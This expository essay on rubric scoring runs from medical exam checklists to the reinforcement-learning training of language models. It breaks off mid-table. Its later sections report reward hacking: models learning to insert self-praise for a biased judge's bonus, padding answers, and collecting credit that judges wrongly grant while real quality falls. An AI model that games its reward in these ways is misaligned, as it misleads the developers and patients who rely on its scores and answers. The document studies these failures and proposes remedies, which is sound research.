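This dispute is older than language models. In the 1960s the educational psychologist Ellis Page developed one of the first computer programs for scoring essays. He called the intrinsic qualities that teachers care about "trins" and their measurable approximations "proxes". Computers then could not assess diction or fluency, but they could count the letters in each word and the words in each essay. Page chose proxes that correlated with human grades and combined them into a predicted grade, which agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with one another. He claimed only that long words tended to accompany good writing, not that they made it good.

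A mention criterion is a proxy in Page's sense. Mentioning the control group is a much better proxy than word length, because the doctor does need to hear about it. But Page weighted each proxy by how well it predicted teachers' grades, so a proxy unrelated to good writing would get little weight. Many AI rubrics lack this safeguard. PRBench's professionals chose their weights by judgement, and nothing in that procedure lowers the weight of a mention that turns out to have little to do with good advice. Even Page's safeguard worked only for essays like the ones he had studied, which were written for human readers. A student who knew what the program counted could have raised his grade by writing more.

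## Checklists and expert judgement in medical examinations

Medical students can also raise a mark by doing more of whatever the examiner counts. Medical schools have scored clinical skills with checklists since the 1970s. They often have a doctor judge the same performance as a whole, so researchers can compare the two marks and see whether each rises with the examinee's experience.

### The objective structured clinical examination

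In a traditional clinical examination, a student's mark depended partly on which patient and examiner the student happened to get. The National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States gave up its oral clinical examination after finding that examiners' marks correlated poorly.

*Assessment of Clinical Competence using Objective Structured Examination* (Harden, Stevenson and colleagues, 1975) described a replacement for the traditional clinical examination in which students rotate round a series of stations in a hospital ward. A student might take a patient's history at one station and interpret laboratory results at another. At some stations, examiners scored the students with a checklist. Harden and colleagues considered this more objective, and noted that a school could settle its marking scheme in advance.

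The format became known as the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Stations usually last five to fifteen minutes, and many use a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case to every student. The examiner or the standardised patient marks each checklist item, such as "asks about allergies", as done or not done. Many examiners also give a global rating, an overall score on a short scale.

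An item like "asks about allergies" works much like a mention criterion. It records that the student asked, but not whether the student had a reason for asking or understood the answer.

### When experienced doctors get the lowest scores

If a checklist measures clinical competence, practising doctors should do better on it than students. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested this with 14 clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents (doctors in postgraduate training) and 14 family physicians. Each conducted two psychiatric interviews, which were marked by checklist and by global rating. The family physicians scored best on the global rating and worst on the checklist.

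The usual explanation is that experts gather less information but choose it better. A novice works through a routine, while an experienced doctor soon suspects a few diagnoses and asks the questions that would tell them apart. A checklist with a mark for every question rewards the novice's way of working.

Suppose a patient has chest pain and the checklist has 20 questions, of which 6 help to distinguish the likely causes. A clerk asks 16 questions but only 3 of the useful ones. A physician asks 10 questions, including all 6 useful ones.

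| | Clerk | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Useful questions asked (out of 6) | 3 | 6 |
| Other questions asked (out of 14) | 13 | 4 |
| Score on the full checklist | 80% | 50% |
| Score on the useful questions alone | 50% | 100% |

If each useful question is worth $w$ points instead of 1, and each of the others is still worth 1, the clerk gets $13 + 3w$ and the physician gets $4 + 6w$. The physician comes out ahead only when $w$ is greater than 3.

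In Messick's terms, the full checklist underrepresents clinical reasoning, because it leaves out how the doctor chose the questions and what she concluded from the answers. Rewarding thoroughness also adds construct-irrelevant variance, because it makes the test too easy for a clerk who has memorised a routine and too hard for a physician who skips questions she doesn't need.

This assumes that thoroughness isn't part of the construct. A school that wants to know whether a student can take a complete history could reasonably count all 20 questions, and experienced doctors may be skipping some questions they ought to ask. The study was also small and covered only one specialty. Examiners may have given the physicians higher global ratings partly for their confident manner, although that wouldn't explain the physicians' low checklist scores.

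Cunnington, Neville and Norman had raised the same worry three years earlier in *The risks of thoroughness* (1996). They wanted to compare the formats without the checklist influencing the global rating, as it may when an examiner completes both. They tested 96 medical students on the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 only a single global rating at each station. Two raters independently assessed a subset of 39 students.

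Checklists and global ratings were equally reliable between raters and across stations, and they correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. These results don't show that thoroughness distorted the checklist scores, despite the paper's title. The students had not yet started clinical training, so few would have learned the expert shortcuts that a checklist can penalise. Cunnington and colleagues suggest that global ratings may be more valid, but they base this on their discussion of the two formats rather than on these results. The results do weaken the main argument for checklists, because the detailed lists produced no more agreement than a single overall rating.

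### Studies in which checklists did as well

The idea that checklists miss growing expertise was so widely accepted that Wood and Pugh called it a doctrine when they re-examined it in 2019. They compared checklist and rating-scale scores at 27 stations, drawn from three sittings of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. At 13 stations, scores rose with training equally on both measures. At one station, only the rating-scale scores rose. The other 13 stations fitted neither pattern. The results therefore give little sign that rating scales tracked training better than checklists, though they don't show that checklists tracked it at every station.

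*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies covering 1,819 trainees. Every study used both checklists and global rating scales to assess people working with a physical simulation, such as a manikin or a virtual-reality device. The table gives the pooled results, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

| | Checklist | Global rating scale |
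|---|---|---|
| Consistency between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Checklists and global scales usually distinguished trainees at different levels about equally well. When one did better, it was typically the global scale. Their scores correlated at 0.76, so the two formats ranked trainees similarly but far from identically.

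The global scale was more consistent between stations, possibly because nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at each one, while a checklist has to be written afresh for every task. The correlation between the two formats may be too high, because the same rater completed both in 39 of the 45 studies. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to cognitive tasks, since nearly all the studies concerned technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy.

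Researchers have closely examined technical skill in echocardiography, the use of ultrasound to image the heart. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), 45 doctors scanned the same healthy man, and an expert scored the recordings without knowing who had made them.

| | Interns | Residents | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
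| Median global rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Median checklist score (out of 440) | 110 | 264 | 307 |

Both the checklist and the global rating separated all three groups. Residents and consultants had the same median global rating, but the consultants' ratings were higher overall. The correlation with level of expertise was 0.76 for the global rating and 0.74 for the checklist.

This checklist was unusual, however, because the expert graded several features of each image from 1 to 5, or gave 0 if the image was missing, rather than ticking it off. Many of its items were therefore closer to soundness criteria than to mention criteria. The study shows that an expert can judge quality piece by piece, but it provides little evidence about lists of things to mention.

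When a second expert scored ten of the scans, consistency was 0.95 for the checklist and 0.61 for the global rating. The checklist's consistency fell to 0.66 after Nielsen and colleagues converted its scores to a scale like that of the global rating. They suggest that much of the difference arose because a one-point disagreement matters more on a scale of 5 than on a scale of 440.

All of these studies except Cunnington and colleagues' rely heavily on seniority as a stand-in for competence. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which skill at echocardiography was unrelated to years of training or number of scans performed. A format whose scores don't correlate with seniority could therefore, in principle, still measure skill.

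### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the tasks differ. A heart scan with missing views is a worse scan, so completeness is part of the construct. In a diagnostic interview, however, leaving out a question may show good judgement. This explanation fits both Hodges and colleagues' psychiatric interviews and the technical skills that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed.

But the type of task doesn't predict very well how closely checklist scores match global ratings. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two formats at 20 stations for 93 Saudi medical students. The share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for ($R^2$) ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 among the history-taking stations and from 0.50 to 0.79 among the procedure stations. The history-taking stations included some of the worst matches and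 one of the best.

The doctors' career stage may also matter. Wood and Pugh's residents were all still in training, when doctors may become more thorough and more discerning at the same time. Hodges and colleagues included practising physicians, who may have stopped following the routine. Nielsen and colleagues' consultants did well on a checklist despite their experience, but they were told to record every recommended view and had a list of the views in front of them.

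Item quality probably matters most for rubric writers, because they can change it. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) used six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that helped distinguish between competing diagnoses. The researchers then scored 155 final-year students' performances on the full lists and on the selected items alone.

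| | Full checklist | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of standardised patients' marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well items separated strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability of scores | 0.504 | 0.533 |

These lists became more consistent as they were shortened, although shorter tests are usually less reliable. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, and that such items add construct-irrelevant variance. The figures mostly measure consistency, so they don't establish that the short lists measured reasoning better, but they show that selecting items for relevance need not reduce agreement. A question that separates two diagnoses can be as easy to tick off as a routine one.

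Yudkowsky and colleagues also found no significant overall difference in how relevant people rated the items on the long and short lists. Reviewers who judge items one at a time may therefore approve items that dilute a score. The same could have happened with the criteria experts endorsed for PRBench. Asking whether a criterion would distinguish a good answer from a bad one is a stronger test than asking whether it is relevant.

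Modern medical checklists often do more than mark each action as done or not done. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year examination in Leeds that focuses on the essential parts of a task, groups small actions into larger items and gives partial credit for some of those items. For instance, a student can earn 0, 2 or 4 points for exploring the strain on a patient's carer.

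Homer and colleagues rescored the examination with every item worth one point and no partial credit. Eight students, about 3% of the year group, would have received a different decision on whether they needed to sit further stations. They estimate that this was around 30% of the students near the pass mark. The original scoring matched examiners' global grades only slightly better, with a median $R^2$ of 0.53 against 0.51. So weights may barely change the overall quality of an examination but still affect who passes.

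Even a well-weighted checklist can leave out something the examiner notices. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, examined one station with 230 students. Twenty-six students passed on the checlist although examiners graded them only borderline, and nine failed on the checklist although examiners thought they had clearly passed. Pell and colleagues suggest that such gaps often arise when a checklist doesn't cover things like unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour. Gaps can also arise because examiners are poorly trained, so the global grade isn't necessarily right.

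### When a checklist produces less agreement

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) found that examiners did not agree on checklists, although the argument for checklists assumes that they do. The study followed 144 Dutch family-practice residents at the end of a two-week emergency course. Each resident treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes, and the rater completed a checklist of critical decisions, a nine-item competency scale and a single global rating.

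To measure agreement, eight raters independently scored videos of 22 residents. The figures below are intraclass correlations, which compare the differences between residents with the disagreement among raters. A figure of 1 would mean that the raters agreed on every score.

| What the raters scored | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Checklist: was the decision correct? | 0.30 |
| Checklist: was it timely? | 0.39 |
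| Clinical competency scale | 0.49 |
| Communication scale | 0.27 |
| Global rating | 0.50 |

Only the communication scale did worse than the checklist. Dankbaar and colleagues estimated that a reliable result would require four raters for the global rating or the clinical scale, but 13 for the correctness of the checklist decisions.

In discussions afterwards, the raters, who included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, said they had disagreed because they had different opinions about which checklist items were relevant. Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, reports that the doctors who write checklists often disagree about this too. Applying a checklist literally can keep such disagreement from showing in the final scores, but these raters apparently did not apply theirs literally.

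To mark "recognizes airway obstruction" as correct, a rater has to infer what the resident has understood and judge whether the response was right. This is a soundness criterion, and its yes-or-no format doesn't make it more checkable. The result therefore doesn't show that simple items are hard to agree on.

A second cause may be that the checklist was too easy. In three of the four cases, residents met more than 90% of the items on average. When scores are this high, an intraclass correlation, like kappa, can be low even if raters agree on most items. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general. One course with one scenario per resident is too little evidence for that, especially since Ilgen and colleagues found high agreement on checklists in their review.

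Wilkinson (2018), in *How not to put the O into an OSCE*, describes a practical reason why more detail can reduce agreement between examiners. He ran an examination with two examiners at each station, and the correlation between their marks ranged from 0.37 to 0.90. He added more checklists to improve agreement, but it stayed the same or fell. Examiners complained that the lists took so much time that they could hardly watch the student. Wilkinson then shortened the lists to reminders of what to look for and let examiners give global ratings, after which agreement improved. His account is a recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that written criteria can guide a judgement without being added up into a score.

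### What carries over to AI answers

Every question a doctor asks takes time. ECFMG, which certifies graduates of foreign medical schools for training in the United States, warned candidates in its *Test-taking Reminders for Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examinees* (2012) that unfocused questions would make it hard to manage their time and might lower their scores.

A language model can easily name extra diagnoses, so a strong model can cover everything on a checklist and still reach the right conclusion. There is therefore little reason to expect the best models to score worst, as the physicians did in Hodges and colleagues' study. Strong and weak models are more likely to get similar scores, because both will have mentioned everything. Similarly, according to Pell and colleagues, the main US licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist because it did not discriminate well between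 candidates.

A thorough answer is easier for a model to write than for a reader to use. If an answer to a patient with chest pain names fifteen possible causes, it may meet every criterion for what it should mention and still leave the patient unsure whether to call an ambulance. Training a model on such criteria may also make its answers longer.

The written part of the same clinical skills examination limited the number of answers a candidate could give, which most AI rubrics don't do. ECFMG's *Clarification on Completing the Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Patient Note* (2013) told candidates to list no more than three possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, with the findings that supported each. A candidate who added an unlikely diagnosis therefore used up a place that a better one could have filled.

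Some reasons examiners disagree apply less to AI judges. An AI judge reading a text doesn't have to look away from the performance to fill in the form. It can also apply a criterion as written, without being swayed by a surgeon's or an anaesthetist's view of its relevance. This should make agreement higher than it was among Dankbaar and colleagues' raters, but it also removes a warning sign, because those raters' disagreement showed that the checklist itself was in dispute.

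The success of global ratings in medicine only weakly supports holistic ratings by AI judges. Most of the global ratings in these studies came from doctors, usually ones who knew the task well. A cheap language model may lack that knowledge, and the judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* passed most flawed reports when they had no rubric. The medical studies are stronger evidence for having experts judge some AI answers as a whole, which costs far more.

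## What happens when models are trained on rubrics that reward presence

A language model can exploit a scoring scheme much more thoroughly than a medical student can, because training scores many thousands of its answers against the rubric and adjusts the model after each batch. Researchers call it reward hacking when this raises the score without a matching gain in quality.

### From a rubric score to a reward

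Developers train models on rubrics by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. A judge marks each answer with the rubric. The algorithm then compares each score $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

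$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers like it more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the doctor's question about blood pressure, and all four wrongly conclude that the drug works. They differ only in the topics they mention, and score 7, 6, 4 and 3 out of 10. Subtracting the mean of 5 and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3, so the model learns to mention more topics. It learns nothing about the conclusion because no answer met the criterion for a correct one, even though that criterion carries the most points.

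Suppose the judge mistakenly credits the third answer with a justified conclusion. Its score rises from 4 to 7 and the mean rises to 5.75, so training encourages an answer it would otherwise have discouraged. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that a single wrong credit can reverse an answer's effect on the model in this way.

Even with a perfect judge, the model has an incentive to pursue easy points. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which the model can already write. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't prove that training will teach models to pursue easy points.

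### Why training enlarges a small fault

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, which resemble the construct, construct-irrelevant variance and error. In a one-off evaluation, the bias affects only answers with the feature the judge favours. If a judge adds 0.5 to any answer that contains self-praise, and one answer in fifty does, the average score is too high by 0.01. But training can make the feature more common, and if every answer comes to contain self-praise, the average is too high by 0.5.

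Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a reward they had deliberately biased. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format), each on two sets of questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell.

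One set of questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 42.8 on it before training, 47.4 after ordinary rubric training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model discovered some features much sooner than others, the earliest at step 68 of training and the latest at step 478. In the three quickest runs, good and bad early answers had the feature about equally often. In the two slowest, the odds that a good answer had it were about half the odds that a bad one did. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying for criteria that check whether an answer mentions something. A mention that usually accompanies good advice is a reasonable proxy in an evaluation, but it may also be among the first things a model learns to exploit in training.

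### When the judge credits what an answer lacks

Mahmoud and colleagues studied reward hacking in May 2026 without planting any bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

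Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their verdicts came from how they applied the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which an answer had just gained credit. Using the rubric's weights, they calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected.

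| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly favoured the answer before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credit the panel rejected during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

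By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet. In models with two and four times as many parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Before training, the weak judge made two to four times as many errors in the answer's favour as the strong judge. Over the training runs, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures count disagreement with the panel's majority and the later ones require a unanimous panel. But it suggests that testing a judge on an untrained model's answers can understate how often it will wrongly give credit during training.

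Training with the weak judge still improved the medical model. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. The weak judge's own scores rose until close to the end, so the decline could not be detected from them.

The panel is made of models, so its verdicts may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared unanimous rejections with roughly 3,000 expert verdicts in each subject. The panel scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that weights passes and failures equally.

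A language model sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs into three types of error:

| Error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Passed an answer that met only some of several requirements |
| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Inferred a claim or a reason that the answer never gave |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim |

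The mix of errors barely changed during training or between subjects, and the strong judge made the same kinds of error as the weak one. The last type includes cases in which the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. These cases made up 21.1% of all errors. In them, the judge treated a criterion that required a specific claim as if it required only a mention of the topic. For example, if a rubric requires an answer to say that the study cannot show what caused the fall in blood pressure, a judge making this error would pass any remark about causes.

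Fan and Yoon tested this more directly with 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion. They had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini, a newer judge, credited 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0% of the answers they had passed, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content reduced approval by only about 11 percentage points more than deleting general statements.

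In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Catching such errors with a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four runs the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking at about the time those scores peaked. But because the method compares the model with answers written to satisfy the rubric, it can't detect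 whether the rubric has the wrong criteria.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the base model it was trained from. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it.

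The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Ryu and colleagues, who repeated this kind of training with a different judge, give examples of what the extra text contains. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, their trained model answered, wrote "Stay well!" and then started again, repeating this until it reached the length limit. In a physics problem, it correctly calculated the work done by a force, then added a verification step that wrongly stated the force was conservative. That would make the work zero, which contradicts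 the calculated answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding answers for what they contain while seldom penalising them for including what they should have left out. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics, and then those in HealthBench. One of the classes, for absence-based criteria, includes tests of correctness.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench | Met before and after training, RubricHub |
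|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% → 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% → 46.1% |
| A particular claim | 49.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% → 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% → 60.4% |
| Style | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% → 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** | **27.6% → 42.5%** |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% → 39.1% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% → 53.0% |
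| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** | **51.6% → 49.6%** |

Criteria that an answer can meet just by mentioning a topic carry very little weight. Most of the weight is on particular claims and lists, so a careful judge would usually require the answer to say something specific. But an answer earns points for every required claim and almost never loses them for a false or useless one, because the rubric's writers can't list in advance all the ways an answer might go wrong.

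The gains also fit the argument about easy points. Success rose by 35 percentage points on safety disclaimers and 23 on topic mentions, but by only 13 on particular claims and 3 on correctness. A model can end any medical answer with a disclaimer, but a correct claim about a particular disease requires knowledge of that disease.

Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of these criteria met. The trained model therefore seems to make more mistakes mainly because its answers contain more claims, which is still a problem for a patient who might act on any one of those mistakes.

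Mahmoud and colleagues state that this evidence is correlational. Each stage of training changes the answers in many ways, so something other than the rubric's balance may have caused the decline in quality. The decline was smaller when they tested the same model on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell by 0.24, and they connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain the smaller decline in ratings from judges who didn't see them.

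The judges without a rubric were also language models, and their prompt favored conciseness and accuracy over completeness. It instructed them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but other judges might give completeness more weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four areas, then asked two models to compare its answers with the untrained model's without using a rubric. The table gives the share of clear decisions that favoured the untrained model.

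| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse after training and creative writing better. They gave opposite verdicts on science, apparently because DeepSeek rated the extra completeness as worth the length and GPT did not. The finding that rubric training made medical answers worse therefore has support from two research groups and several judges, but it does not hold for every kind of answer.

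To find out what causes the harm, researchers have to change the reward and see whether the harm changes too. Three papers did this between August and October 2026.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the rubrics unchanged but ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between those answers stayed fair. A stock phrase that meets one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects scores well whichever criteria remain.

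The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train models of three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the results. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table shows results for the largest models. Averages cover steps 400 to 600, and false credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected.

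| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude's average score late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| False credits late in training | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline, especially in science, but hardly raised the peak. A developer would have done better to stop ordinary training at its peak, where the model scored 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, compared with late-training averages of 30.1% and 57.4% with dropout. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge, while dropout needs no extra grading. The main drawback of dropout is the risk of dropping too much. At 60%, the medical score was slightly lower than without dropout.

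Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and results can vary between runs. For the middle-sized medical model, two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. That three-point difference between runs is larger than the two-point gain in medicine, so the seven-point gain in science looks more convincing.

This remedy mainly addresses the judge's errors. The criteria stay the same, and Claude also graded by rubric, so the experiment can't show whether people would find the answers better overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that methods that act only during training don't repair the rubric's defects.

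### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, blames the way rubrics add up points. The proposed method, ProRubric, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into between two and five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

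$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Isolated easy points lose most of their value under this formula. Suppose a group has five criteria, and the model meets each of the other four half the time, independently. Meeting the fifth then earns the group's points only $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the time. If the model meets each of the other four 90% of the time, meeting the fifth earns the points 66% of the time. The model therefore gains most by completing groups it has nearly completed already.

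In the blood pressure rubric, a developer could group the criterion for mentioning the missing control group with the one about the conclusion. Answer A, which mentions the problem but then ignores it, would fall from 7 to 5, while Answer B would stay at 7. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition under which the answer fails, such as delaying urgent care.

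The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. On these criteria it agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

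| How the training reward used the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, with the wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Read as a whole and given one mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

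Ordinary rubric training more than halved appropriateness while raising coverage. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the loss. A single overall mark did as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the important change was no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

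No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The groups' points are still added together, so the model can still earn more of them by writing more, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. But the untrained model's answers leave out much of what the detailed criteria require.

Before training anything, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's medical answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a specific item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4 points, and removing the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Both of these changes are within the noise, since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point. When the researchers grouped the criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

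These edits suggest that a model can earn credit for content with little substance, at least in medicine. In science, merely naming an item earned no credit, yet appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points on a separate test. The model had to add real substance to score in science, and it added more than the question needed, so mentions without substance are only part of the explanation.

The method addresses the rubric, mostly through its scoring formula, but makes the judge's job harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common error was partial credit for compound criteria, and every group is a large compound criterion. This may be why grouping the original wording helped so little in science, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that long groups overburdened the judge. Grouping takes little compute, since a model does it once before training. ProRubric scored slightly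 lower than ordinary rubric training (61.1 versus 62.9) on a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is an advantage.

### Charging for unnecessary and false sentences

In October 2026 Ryu and colleagues proposed FORK, a reward that penalizes content that is not in the rubric. An ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the required content an answer includes. FORK also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and true.

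The judge first splits an answer into sentences and matches them to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all the criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is true. The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

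$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Precision and recall count equally when $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ favours recall. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric but in which only 30% of the sentences are useful scores 0.44. An answer with 60% on each measure scores 0.60, so padding an answer to cover more of the rubric no longer raises the score.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several simpler changes, including two that test the presence explanation directly. If the shortage of absence-based criteria causes the harm, giving those criteria more weight or adding new ones should reduce it. In one run, they had a model increase the weights of the existing absence-based criteria. In another, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct.

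| Training reward (medical questions) | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the base model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
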